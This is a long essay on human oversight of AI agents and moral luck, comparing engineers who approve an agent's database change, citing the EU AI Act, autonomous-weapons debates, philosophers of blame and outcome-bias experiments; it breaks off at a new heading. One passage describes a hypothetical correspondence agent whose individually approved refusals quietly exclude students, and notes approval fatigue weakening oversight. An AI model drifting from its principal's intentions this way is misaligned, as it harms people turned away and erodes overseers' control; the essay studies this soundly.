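People with six options felt more responsible for the last crash than people with one, even though nobody could have prevented it. This suggests that a feeling of responsibility depends partly on how much choice a person appears to have, so it's weak evidence of how much control they had. An engineer may therefore be wrong when she insists that the loss was all her fault, or when she says that she only pressed the button.

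Whether refusing would have prevented the harm matters more than whether the screen had a reject button. The group with one action was in much the same position as someone approving an agent's proposal with one click. They could accept or reject the action, but rejecting it wouldn't save the drone. Participants rejected every action offered in fewer than 2% of decisions. Ruth's position was better because refusing would have kept the data safe.

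The restriction also had a benefit. In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the right action available, and people with only that action made better and faster decisions than everyone else. Removing bad options can therefore improve results while leaving the overseer with little to be responsible for. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices instead. A prompt whose only buttons are "Approve" and "Approve all" would be a pseudo-choice, because it gives the overseer no way to refuse.

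### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, must design them so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and stop the system.

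Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) say the two articles divide the work, so that the provider makes oversight possible and the deployer organises it. Compliance Kit's practitioner guide, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, summarises the deployer's duty as assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

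Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers understanding, refusing and stopping, but doesn't mention time limits or penalties for refusing. A person with ten seconds to decide can hardly interpret the system's output, and an employee who loses money for each refusal arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. The requirement to be aware of automation bias looks weak by comparison, because a person can know that people trust machines too much and still do it.

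These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

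An agent that reorganises a company's own customer database would probably not count as high-risk even then, but a reviewer can still use the two articles as a checklist. If Ruth's employer gave her no training and no authority to refuse, it fell short of what the EU will soon expect for more dangerous systems.

### Military commanders and approval in advance

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about when a person must exercise control. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders can keep enough control by following a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Civilians face a similar question when they choose between approving each of an AI agent's commands and giving it standing permission.

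Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being close to the action in time or space. But they doubt that following current procedures is enough. A commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, the chance of enemy tampering and whether the staff could switch the weapon off in time, and might not be able to do so even with an official duty to consider all this.

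Devitt reports Miller's (2020) view that meaningful control of a weapon is whatever control commanders need to fulfil their legal duty to prevent their forces from violating the laws of war. They must understand the weapon's purpose and limits and restrict where and when it operates. Where there are many civilians, they may need to supervise it more closely. By this standard, Ruth needed enough control to protect the customer records, and she would have needed more if the records had been medical.

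Baum and colleagues argue that approving actions one at a time can't provide enough control over an AI agent, however attentive the approver. They imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines each meeting for a good reason, either because the slot is taken or because the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students. The leader would never have wanted this, yet she could have approved every refusal without noticing the pattern.

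They propose that she write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which values matter and when it must ask her. She then looks for patterns in its logs and revises the instructions. But instructions and logs can create an illusion of control if nobody acts on them. If she gave standing permission, a reviewer should therefore look for evidence that she read the logs and changed something as a result.

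### Luck in being the person on duty

Approvers with the same screen, powers and training still face different requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous in a way that is hard to spot. An engineer who reviews 200 requests a year has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of these. A night worker who reviews 4,000 has a 98% chance, and will see four on average. If a company counts incidents per person, the night worker will look careless even if the two are equally good at the job.

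In Anthropic's experiment, testers were more than three times as likely to refuse a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 prompts. An approver usually doesn't choose when such a command arrives, but she may have chosen to work through 50 prompts without a break.

This is circumstantial luck, which comes before the decision, whereas luck in the result comes after it. We can isolate luck in the result by comparing people who made the same decision, like Ruth and Omar. For circumstantial luck, we have to ask what other approvers would have done with the same request at the same point in a shift.

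A company can test whether the sign-off gave real control by copying Anthropic's method and showing several approvers a harmless imitation of the request. If nine out of ten approve it, the company learns little about the original approver from that person's decision. If only one in ten does, the original approver has little basis for claiming that anyone would have approved it.

The control principle, applied strictly, implies that a careless colleague who was on holiday deserves as much blame as the careless approver who was on duty. That is harder to accept than treating Ruth and Omar alike, because Omar approved a change without checking the backup, while the colleague approved nothing. An employer can hardly discipline someone for an approval they would have given if they had been on duty.

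## Deciding whether the result can change what the approver deserves

Ruth and Omar knew the same things, had the same control and skipped the same $200 check. Both were careless. The remaining question is whether Ruth deserves more blame than Omar because her company lost its data. Philosophers have argued about this kind of luck for fifty years without settling the matter, though they disagree about less than one might expect.

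### Nagel's argument that the subtraction never stops

The obvious way to treat Ruth and Omar alike is to judge only their decisions. We ignore everything that happened after they clicked and assess each choice by its motives and intentions. Adam Smith defended this rule in the eighteenth century, although he admitted that actual consequences affect our feelings in almost every particular case.

Nagel objects that once we start subtracting luck, we have no reason to stop. We ignored the lost data because Ruth didn't control whether the backup was sound. But she didn't control which request reached her either, or the upbringing that made her hasty. Nagel adds, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, that luck can affect even the decision itself, since a coughing fit can interfere with it as surely as outside events can interfere with a bullet. If we subtract all of this, nothing remains that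 we could blame or praise Ruth for.

Nagel denies that the control principle must be false, because he doesn't think it is a rough generalisation that a few counterexamples could refute. Each time we notice another way in which someone lacked control, the lack of control itself seems to matter. He compares the problem to scepticism about knowledge, where applying our ordinary standards consistently threatens nearly every claim to know anything.

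Nagel also doesn't dismiss our ordinary judgments as passing emotion. Someone who has left a baby in a bath with the water running realises, on the way upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. Ruth could make the same kind of judgment in the minute between clicking and finding out whether the backup works. So at least some of the extra blame doesn't come from the shock of seeing the damage, though people can hold a judgment steadily and still be mistaken.

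Nagel thinks that in a sense the problem has no solution, which is little help to a manager who has to write an incident report. Anyone who does offer a solution has to explain why the luck they exclude differs from the luck they accept.

### Gauguin and the lorry driver

Nagel wrote his essay as a reply to Bernard Williams, who had asked whether some decisions can be justified only in retrospect. Williams imagines a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. The painter cares about what he owes them, and he can't know in advance whether he has the talent. Williams holds that only success could justify his choice, and that no rule available beforehand could. A rule permitting great artists to leave is useless to someone who doesn't yet know whether he is one, and a rule permitting anyone who is convinced he is a great artist to leave would reward self-delusion.

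The painter would be proved wrong only if he failed as a painter. If an injury on the way to Tahiti ends his career, he never finds out whether he was wrong.

By Williams's own account, Omar can't use this argument to say that success justified his approval. The painter's choice is special because it shapes the life from which he will later look back on it. Most decisions belong to a continuing series, where people mainly assess how they decided. Database changes clearly belong to such a series. Ines decided well, so she can regret the lost data without wishing she had decided differently. Omar should resolve to test the next backup, even though his mistake did no harm.

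Williams also mentions a trustee who gambles with children's money. The trustee isn't entitled to do this even if the children get all the winnings, and winning doesn't weaken the objection at all. Omar was looking after other people's records, so he is much closer to the trustee than to the painter.

Nagel doubted that the painter's justification was moral at all. If success settles how he feels about his life but gives him no justification to offer his family, those feelings needn't be moral. Williams later partly agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that immunity to luck is built into our idea of morality, and argued that morality therefore matters less than people suppose. Luck can still bear on the wider question of how to live. Ruth may come to see the lost database as the event that ended her career, and she may be right, but her employer can't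 infer from this how much blame she deserves.

Agent-regret, the feeling of a lorry driver who blamelessly kills a child, is the part of Williams's argument that bears most on Ines. Even a passenger in the cab would not feel it. Friends rightly try to talk the driver out of it, but we would have doubts about him if they succeeded too easily. Williams suggests that a person regards the harm merely as something to be compensated if learning that an insurer had paid the victim would settle their unease. By this test, Ines feels agent-regret if she would still want to do something for the customers herself once they had their money. Williams allows that such feelings can become irrational and self-punishing, but he thinks it would be a kind of insanity never to have them.

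### Responsible for more, but equally to blame

Michael Zimmerman separates what a person is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, explains the distinction with Sally, who drives home drunk. In one version she hits a kerb, and in another she also kills a pedestrian. In Zimmerman's view, she is responsible for more events if she kills someone, but equally blameworthy either way. Likewise, Ruth is responsible for a careless approval and a lost database, and Omar only for a careless approval. Ruth can therefore be to blame for the loss without deserving more blame than Omar.

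Zimmerman extends this reasoning to people who never had the chance to do wrong. In an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, two judges would each take a bribe, but only one is offered one. Zimmerman thinks they are equally blameworthy. The judge who gets no offer isn't responsible for anything, but he is blameworthy because of what he would freely have done. On this view, Ruth's careless colleague who was on holiday deserves as much blame as she does, and so does every engineer who would have skipped the check.

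Hartman objects that there is no end to what people would do in other circumstances, and Zimmerman grants that his view "opens up the floodgates". A mild-mannered woman might, in some remote set of circumstances, organise a genocide, but it is hard to believe that this makes her as blameworthy as someone who did. Rik Peels tries to avoid this problem by counting only what could easily have happened. Hartman replies with the case of Ben, an ordinary man whose parents nearly boarded a plane that would have crashed because of a maintenance error. Had they died, Ben would have murdered several of the airline's staff. Since this could easily have happened, Peels's rule implies that Ben is blameworthy for murders he never thought of committing.

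Norvin Richards has a less demanding explanation: results matter because they reveal fault. We rarely know how careless someone was, and a loss is evidence of carelessness, as we saw when calculating how often losses follow skipped checks. Richards thinks that people can deserve the same treatment even when we don't know enough to be entitled to give it to them. While Omar's skipped check remains hidden, his manager has no grounds for blaming him. Once the logs show that both engineers skipped the check, the loss provides no further evidence of fault, and Ruth should no longer receive extra blame. If a manager still feels that she deserves more, Richards needs a different explanation.

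### Blame and the reactions that go with it

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor suggest what that something else might be. They describe two drunk drivers, Arnold and Brian, who run a red light. Arnold gets home safely, but Brian kills a pedestrian. A third driver, Cynthia, drives as cautiously as possible but kills someone who crosses unexpectedly. Arnold corresponds to Omar, Brian to Ruth and Cynthia to Ines.

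What Brian did was worse than what Arnold did in the sense that it led to a worse event, but that alone doesn't make Brian more blameworthy. An earthquake that kills thousands is also worse than one that kills a few, and nobody blames an earthquake. Brian also performed a killing and Arnold didn't, but Enoch and Marmor argue that every action has many true descriptions, and a person is morally responsible for it under only some of them. If the pedestrian Brian killed was about to discover a cure for AIDS, then Brian also prevented the cure, yet we would hesitate to hold him responsible for millions of deaths. Similarly, Ruth and Omar both approved a dangerous change without checking the backup, and only Ruth destroyed the customer records, but we still need a further reason to blame her under that description.

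They mainly propose distinguishing blameworthiness from the reactions that usually go with it, such as anger, punishment and remorse. Blameworthiness affects which reactions are justified, but so do deterrence, the cost of punishing people and the limits of our evidence. A company could therefore treat Ruth more severely than Omar without believing that she deserves more blame. One reason to do so, according to the philosopher Henning Jensen, is that everyone sometimes takes careless risks, and nobody could live by a standard that assigned full blame for every one. People who do cause harm can restore some of their integrity by making amends.

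This distinction is useful, but it can also become an excuse, because a manager who has decided to punish Ruth can nearly always find a practical reason afterwards. One way to test the reason is to ask whether the manager would accept it if Omar's skipped check came to light. For instance, if the purpose is to deter engineers from skipping checks, that reason applies to Omar as well.

Enoch and Marmor find agent-regret harder to explain away than punishment, because they agree that Brian ought to feel it. They imagine someone who has to guess which of two identical handles will save a hundred people and which will do nothing, and who guesses wrong. They think it would be irrational for this person to feel guilty, and infer that agent-regret in ordinary cases comes partly from reasonable doubts about whether one was careful enough. This fits Ines, who will probably wonder whether she should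 have tested a second backup. But such doubts seem unlikely to explain agent-regret fully, since a lorry driver who watched camera footage that cleared him completely would presumably still feel worse than his passenger.

In later work, Enoch compares moral judgments with judgments of rationality. When a basketball coach chooses who takes the last shot of a tied game, we can judge how rational the choice was from the chances as the coach knew them, whether or not the ball goes in. If we can judge rationality without considering luck, it seems we can judge blame that way too. Enoch adds that we have reason to want such judgments, because how well people chose in their circumstances predicts their later decisions better than how things turned out. Omar's manager can learn quite a lot about how he will handle the next request from the check he skipped, and almost nothing from his success.

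### Talbert's argument from resentment

Most of these arguments rest on the control principle, so they are open to Nagel's reply that control is lacking everywhere. Matt Talbert's argument doesn't depend on that principle. He starts from the idea that a blameworthy person is a fitting target of resentment, and that resentment is a response to someone's disregard for other people. Ruth showed disregard in being willing to risk other people's records to save $200. Omar showed exactly as much, and the loss of a database doesn't add to it.

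He supports this with some puzzles about causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Two assassins shoot a man, and either bullet would have killed him. Two others shoot a tougher man, who dies only because both bullets hit. Which pair contributed more to their victim's death depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, the first pair contributed more, because each of them supplied all that was needed. If it means making a difference, the second pair contributed more, because either of them could have prevented the death by holding fire. Talbert argues that we can decide how much to resent the assassins without settling this, so how much they contributed seems irrelevant to how blameworthy they are. A result could surely add to someone's blame only through that person's contribution to it, so the result seems irrelevant too.

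The same can happen with approvals. Suppose Ruth and a colleague both approved the change without checking it, and neither relied on the other. We can decide how careless Ruth was without knowing whether the software required one approval or two. This is also a reason not to treat Beckers's degrees of responsibility as degrees of blame, since Omar's degree was zero only because nothing was lost.

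Gerald Lang has defended the opposite view with a case about two people, Dylan and Akira, who are both disposed to harm strangers without justification. Each picks one of two buttons at random. Dylan's button kills ten people and Akira's breaks one person's arm. Lang argues that the deaths make Dylan's intention worse than Akira's. Talbert accepts that it is more regrettable that Dylan had the intention, but denies that the intention shows more disregard for people. Talbert seems right, since neither Dylan nor Akira knew what either button would do.

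Talbert's account has more difficulty with people who forget. Ruth chose to skip the check, but an engineer who meant to check and forgot may have shown no disregard for anyone, like the mother who left her dog in the hot car. If so, it is unclear why we should blame that engineer at all, whether or not the data survives.

### The case for resultant luck

Michael Moore argues that people who cause harm are more blameworthy than people who merely risk it, because this best explains our feelings. We resent people more when they cause harm, and we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. When we face a decision, we also feel that its consequences matter to the moral quality of what we choose.

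Moore also has an explanation for why the control principle seems attractive. By "luck" people usually mean something freakish. A gunman who hits his target isn't lucky in this sense, although he had no control over whether a hurricane-force wind would blow the bullet away. Moore thinks morality should ignore freak events, and that we mistake this rule for a much stronger one about control. Ruth's loss was hardly a freak event, because it was what the check was meant to prevent. Ines's loss comes closer to being one, because the chance of it after a successful test was one in five hundred.

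The argument's weak point is the inference from people's feelings to blameworthiness. People would feel the same way if they mistook the damage for evidence of greater carelessness, and experiments on ordinary judgments suggest that they often make this mistake.

Michael Otsuka replaces the control principle with a more modest one, that people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided all blame. Once someone has passed up that chance, the amount of blame can depend on how the risk turns out. Ruth could have avoided blame by spending $200, but she took the risk instead, so she can't complain if the loss makes her more blameworthy. Ines took proper care, so her loss doesn't make her blameworthy.

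This removes much of the apparent unfairness, but Omar made the same gamble. Otsuka's principle explains why it wouldn't be unfair for Ruth to deserve more blame than Omar, but not why losing a gamble should make a person more blameworthy than winning it. Zimmerman can account for the difference we notice by saying Ruth is responsible for more things.

### Whether anyone can reject only resultant luck

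The strongest argument for resultant luck is that nobody can consistently reject it while accepting luck in circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Hartman's version, which involves three would-be murderers. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman argues that if luck makes Sneezy less blameworthy than Off-Target, it should also make Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye, since the two pairs are so alike.

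In the approval case, suppose a fifth engineer, Lena, has decided to approve the same change without checking it. Before she can click, a fire alarm empties the building and the request expires. A manager who blames Lena less than Omar has let luck affect blame, and has to explain why luck can't also justify blaming Omar and Ruth differently.

Zimmerman would say that Lena, Omar and Ruth are equally blameworthy. Enoch and Marmor would agree, and add that we hesitate over Lena because we can't be sure she would have clicked. They think this kind of doubt also explains why we condemn people more the closer they come to acting. But there is hardly any doubt that Lena would have clicked.

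Other philosophers reject the comparison itself. Luck in circumstances seems to matter most in cases like Nagel's man in Argentina, who never became a camp officer and never formed the intention to do anything terrible. Sneezy had already decided to kill, so perhaps she is as blameworthy as Off-Target, while the man in Argentina is less blameworthy than an actual officer. On this view, the officer and the man in Argentina differ in what they chose, which Off-Target and Bulls-Eye don't, so the analogy no longer supports resultant luck. Among the engineers, this groups Lena with Omar and Ruth, because she had made up her mind, but excludes the colleague on holiday, who hadn't decided anything. Most employers would probably think something close to this if they had all the facts.

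Eduardo Rivera-López would let luck affect what people deserve only where we couldn't hold anyone responsible otherwise. If we ignored everything that depends on circumstances, we would have nobody left to judge, but we can ignore results and still judge decisions. Hartman thinks this view needs further defence, because someone who believes in resultant luck has no reason to accept that luck counts only where responsibility requires it.

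The argument weakens Talbert's position the least. He never excluded results because people don't control them, so he can accept that luck made Ruth hasty and brought her the request. He denies only that the lost data shows any further disregard for the customers.

Hartman also argues that fairness doesn't require us to exclude luck. We can hold Thomson's two judges to the same standard, that people are blameworthy only for what they actually do, and still blame only the one who took the bribe. This isn't arbitrary, and neither is a rule that blames engineers for the damage they carelessly cause. But a company could also evenly apply a rule that doubled the blame for approvals made on Tuesdays, so we still need a reason to think that damage is relevant to blame and the day of the week isn't.

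The case against resultant luck seems stronger. Ruth has more to answer for than Omar, but the arguments for blaming her more mostly depend either on feelings that have other explanations or on an analogy that Talbert can accept without changing his view of results. Some philosophers who have spent decades on the problem reject this conclusion.

### What Wolf's virtue would ask of Ines

Susan Wolf thinks that even if results don't affect blame, a decent person in Ines's position wouldn't go home as soon as she learned from the log that she wasn't to blame. In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) describes an unnamed virtue: taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, including those one isn't to blame for. She compares it to generosity because it involves giving more than justice requires. *Being Moved*, a thesis about Wolf's idea, adds that it helps explain why people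 feel moved to give time and resources to problems they became involved in by accident.

For Ines, this would probably mean staying to help rebuild the records. She might also offer to speak to customers who want to hear from the person who approved the change, and warn other teams that a backup can pass its test and still fail. It wouldn't mean confessing to a fault she didn't commit, and it probably wouldn't mean giving up her savings, since a generous person doesn't have to give away everything.

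Nobody else may demand this of her. Her employer can require an explanation, because Duff's answerability applies even to blameless harm, and can assign repair work as part of her ordinary job. But a manager who tells Ines to give up her weekends because the loss is "hers" is treating a voluntary sacrifice as an obligation. If she says that she feels responsible, a reviewer shouldn't record it as an admission of fault. Wolf's virtue is easy to exploit because conscientious people offer the most help and are also the most likely to have made the check.

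Ruth's position is different. Some of what Ines would be giving freely, Ruth owes, because Ruth's carelessness led to the loss.

Moore objects that if people who cause more harm should blame themselves more, we have no good reason to deny that they are more blameworthy. Ines seems to be a counterexample. She should take on more responsibility than Paul, who has nothing to repair, but taking responsibility is different from blaming oneself, and neither of them is to blame for anything.

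Darren Domsky's objection is harder to answer. He points out that we judge the person who caused the harm to be more blameworthy, as well as wanting them to feel worse about it. The virtue Wolf describes doesn't explain that judgment, so Wolf would need help from an account like Richards's. *Being Moved* argues instead that Wolf's account doesn't go far enough.

Margaret Urban Walker goes further than Wolf and treats this kind of reliability as a reason to accept moral luck. In her view, people who take responsibility only for what they control can't be depended on to do their share of caring and cleaning up. That seems too pessimistic, because an engineer can believe that results never affect blame and still believe that people should help repair the damage they cause.

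### Credit for a reckless approval that pays off

Omar made the company $3,000 and saved it $200, and Nagel's view gives some support for praising him. The Decembrists would be heroes if they had overthrown the tsar, and Nagel thinks the result of an uncertain decision like theirs can even turn blame into praise. But he also thinks some actions are so risky that no result can make them right, and Omar had no great cause to weigh against the risk he took with other people's records.

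Even a firm believer in resultant luck has a reason not to praise Omar. Nagel's rough rule was that blame depends on the product of fault and harm. If credit likewise depends on the product of merit and benefit, Omar gets none, because skipping the check had no merit. By this rule, Paul would deserve more credit than Ines, since both were careful and only his change worked. Nagel does see a moral difference between rescuing someone from a burning building and dropping them from a twelfth-storey window while trying. Anyone who rejects resultant luck would give Ines and Paul equal credit and say that Paul's colleagues are congratulating him on something other than his merit.

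Enoch and Marmor treat praise as they treat punishment. Debbie risks her life to rescue a drowning child, and Edward would have done the same but never had the chance. They are equally praiseworthy, yet it makes sense to celebrate only Debbie because her story gives other people an example to follow. By that standard, praising Ines in public would teach other engineers to make the check, while praising Omar would teach them to skip it and so would be a mistake even if it cheered everyone up. Few companies are likely to praise Ines in the week they lose a database, although engineers may need the lesson most then.

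Rewards are a separate matter from what people deserve. Enoch and Marmor point out that someone who makes a sound investment and loses money isn't to blame, but isn't entitled to get the money back either. A company may also pay bonuses by results without implying that anyone deserved them. It would then pay Omar a bonus but not Ines. Since an unchecked change works 98% of the time, its engineers would soon notice that they can usually get the bonus without checking.

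In the earlier example of a failing database, stopping to check would do more harm than it could prevent. An engineer who recognised this and approved at once would deserve credit for good judgment, even if the data was then lost. Omar's approval looks the same from the outside, but it shouldn't be confused with the engineer's bold and sound decision, because the two knew different things.

Luck also affects who gets the chance to earn credit. Hill describes a man called Frankie, who comes across an incapacitated stranger on his way home and calls for help. Plenty of people would have done the same but never met the stranger. The philosopher Philip Swenson has suggested that this may not be unfair. Suppose that someone has a 90% chance of rescuing a drowning child, and would earn 10 units of praise for doing so and 90 units of blame for failing to. Before she acts, her expected desert is

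0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

which is the same as that of a person who meets nobody. If four engineers in five make the backup check, Swenson's idea would balance one unit of credit for checking against four units of blame for skipping it. An engineer who is never asked to approve anything would then be no better or worse off in expectation. The numbers are obviously artificial, but they fit the common feeling that an easy precaution earns little praise and that leaving it out is a serious failing. One difficulty is that a person can deserve blame for forgetting to act, without having made any choice. What then separates her from someone who never had the opportunity is partly the opportunity itself, and that was luck.

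### The four engineers compared

None of these philosophers wrote about approving database changes, so the table applies their positions to the example.

| Position | Ruth | Omar | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | To blame, and responsible for the loss as well | As much to blame as Ruth | Responsible for a loss, but not to blame | Not to blame |
| Richards | To blame, with the loss as evidence of it | As much to blame, but harder to catch | Not to blame, once the log shows the check | Not to blame |
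| Enoch and Marmor | To blame, and harsher treatment may be justified | As much to blame as Ruth | Not to blame, though regret is understandable | Not to blame |
| Talbert | To blame for disregarding the customers | As much to blame as Ruth | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Moore, Otsuka and Hartman | More to blame than Omar | To blame | Not to blame | Not to blame, and perhaps due more credit than Ines |
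| Wolf | To blame, and should help repair the loss | As much to blame as Ruth | Not to blame, but should offer more than she owes | Not to blame, with nothing to repair |

Nagel has no row because he thinks we are committed both to blaming Ruth more and to the principle that forbids it.

Everyone in the table blames Omar but not Ines. They disagree only about whether Ruth deserves more blame than Omar. A company can therefore settle most of the matter without taking sides. It can decide how serious it considers a skipped check, apply that judgment to both Ruth and Omar, and ask anyone who wants to blame Ruth more to justify the difference. Companies probably go furthest wrong with Omar, because he usually gets no blame and may even get a bonus.

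## Correcting for the effect of knowing the result

A manager who reviews Ruth's approval already knows that the data is gone. People tend to judge the same decision more harshly after a bad result than after a good one, even when they think the result shouldn't matter. This is called the outcome effect. Much of it seems to come from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been more likely once one knows that it happened. A manager who wants to correct for the outcome effect should therefore probably start with the estimate of how likely the harm was.

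### A heart operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey ran the best-known experiments on the outcome effect. In the first, published in 1988, 20 students read about 15 medical decisions, including pairs that differed only in whether the treatment worked. They rated the same decision higher when the treatment worked. The sample was small, and some students remembered their earlier rating of a matching case and repeated it.

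Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version of one case. Chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Depending on the version, the man or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds or fails. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct).

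This decision can be rated without knowing the result. If patients who survive the operation live to 70 on average, the man can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with it and 10 without it. Yet the decision's average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

The drop was larger when the physician had decided (from 1.81 to 0.45) than when the patient had (from 1.76 to 0.90). Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An engineer who approves a change to other people's records is more like the physician, so she may face the larger effect. The average rating stayed above zero even after a failure, so people thought less of the decision but did not condemn it.

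Most participants saw nothing wrong with considering the result. Only 44 said they should probably or definitely ignore it, and even they gave lower ratings after a failure (0.96) than after a success (1.71). The size of this gap is uncertain with so few people, but a manager who believes that results shouldn't count is probably still influenced by them.

The participants also rated the decision maker as more responsible for a success (6.01 on a seven-point scale) than for a failure (5.51). Aiyer and colleagues found this surprising because earlier research on road accidents had linked worse results to more responsibility. Participants who read about a success were also more likely to think that most others would have made the same choice. If managers react the same way, Omar's unchecked approval will look like both good judgement and normal practice.

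### Reading one case or both

The result affects blame less when people can compare a lucky person with an unlucky one. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), used a case much like Nagel's baby in the bath. Anna fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stand beside it and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. When she comes back, he has drowned. Beth does exactly the same and finds her son where she left him.

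When 196 people each read about only one of the mothers, those who read about Anna judged her more harshly than those who read about Beth judged Beth, with an effect size of 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. Among another 95 people who read about both mothers and rated each, 87% blamed them equally and 64% thought they deserved equal punishment.

Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle of moral luck does not arise, because most people don't have the intuition behind it once they think about both cases. That seems too strong, since the puzzle could remain even if only philosophers had the intuition. But the finding weakens arguments such as Moore's, which start from what people ordinarily feel. It also suggests why the practical problem persists, since Ruth's manager has no reason to think about Omar, who works for another company and whose change went smoothly.

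In a further experiment, 566 people each read about either Anna or Beth, then answered questions about what she knew and how likely an accident had been. Anna's readers did not rate the mother's knowledge higher than Beth's readers did, but they agreed more strongly that she should have believed an accident was likely. They also put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among Beth's readers. Even 47% is surely far too high for five minutes beside a bath.

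The result therefore affected people's view of what the mother should have known. A reviewer has to make the same judgment when deciding whether an approver took reasonable care. A manager can be fair about what Ruth knew and still hold her to a higher standard because of the loss.

### How a flood comes to look likely

Kneer and Skoczeń followed this up in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023) with ten experiments and 2,043 participants. In their main story, a strawberry farmer called Ms Russel houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She usually takes precautions against flooding, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one ending, the river stays low. In the other, an unexpected downpour floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die.

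The first experiment had 169 participants, each of whom read one ending. Those who read about the flood thought that it had been more likely and that Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry year. They also thought she was more negligent. The effect was 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect on one judgement passes through another. For blame, the main path went in this order:

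1. People learned that the flood had happened.
2. They concluded that Ms Russel had had less reason to expect a dry year.
3. They judged her more negligent for not recognising the risk.
4. They blamed her more.

After accounting for steps 2 and 3, the analysis found no significant direct effect of the flood on blame. But about two thirds of the flood's effect on punishment was direct, so the deaths themselves made people want to punish Ms Russel more.

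The same pattern appeared with a story about a driver who speeds through a usually deserted intersection to test a repaired car, and either meets nobody or injures another driver. When people compared the two versions, 86% blamed the drivers equally, but only 48% gave them equal punishment.

Mediation analysis relies on correlations between answers, so it can't prove which judgement came first. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues think that people often want to blame whoever caused harm and then judge that person negligent to justify it. If so, correcting the risk estimate would not address the cause of the blame. Researchers could test this by varying how careful the person really was and checking whether blame changes accordingly.

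### Why punishment follows a different rule

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) ran such a test in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*. A man comes home early and hears noises upstairs, knowing that his family is away. In the second of two experiments, with 241 participants, he goes up with a gun, a baseball bat or nothing, in which case he only calls out. The person upstairs is either a family friend, who dies, or a burglar, who runs off unharmed.

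People rated Garmess's negligence at 7.0 out of 10 with the gun, 5.1 with the bat and 1.3 unarmed, and they blamed him in the same order. When he was unarmed, they gave him little blame or punishment even if the friend fell down the stairs and died. This is hard to explain if people blame first and look for reasons afterwards, though Nobes and colleagues accept that blame may also affect judgments of negligence.

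When Garmess was armed but the burglar escaped, people considered him negligent and blameworthy but gave him little or no punishment. Most people seemed to punish only when the person was negligent and harm followed. In an earlier study by Nobes and Martin, a driver steers through a pile of leaves that hides either some sticks or two children. Only 3% of participants would jail her for running over the sticks, but 80% would jail her for at least several months for running over the children.

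People who followed this rule would punish only Ruth among the engineers. They would blame Omar if they found out about the skipped check, but they would not punish him. They would neither blame nor punish Ines, because she was careful.

Being careful protects Ines only if people know about it. Nobes and Martin also found that participants who had no information about the driver's care considered her as negligent as those who had read that she was negligent did. If the log doesn't record the backup test, many people will assume that Ines skipped it.

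It is less clear why punishment should depend so much on harm. Nobes and colleagues speculate that people have evolved or learned to punish where it will discourage future harm, even though they usually feel they are giving someone what he deserves. Kneer and Skoczeń similarly point out, as Enoch and Marmor argued, that punishment has practical purposes such as deterrence.

The evidence for this rule is mixed. In the first Garmess experiment, which had 300 participants, Garmess killed either a burglar or an innocent friend. The result had no direct effect on punishment once the analysis took negligence into account, perhaps because both endings involved a death. An earlier study by Mazzocco and colleagues found slightly more blame for the friend's death even when Garmess was unarmed. These stories are also dramatic, and a lost database may affect blame less than a drowned child does. Nobes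 and colleagues cite Robbennolt's (2000) review of older studies, which found an average correlation of only 0.17 between how bad a result was and how much people blamed someone for it.

### Bias or reasonable inference

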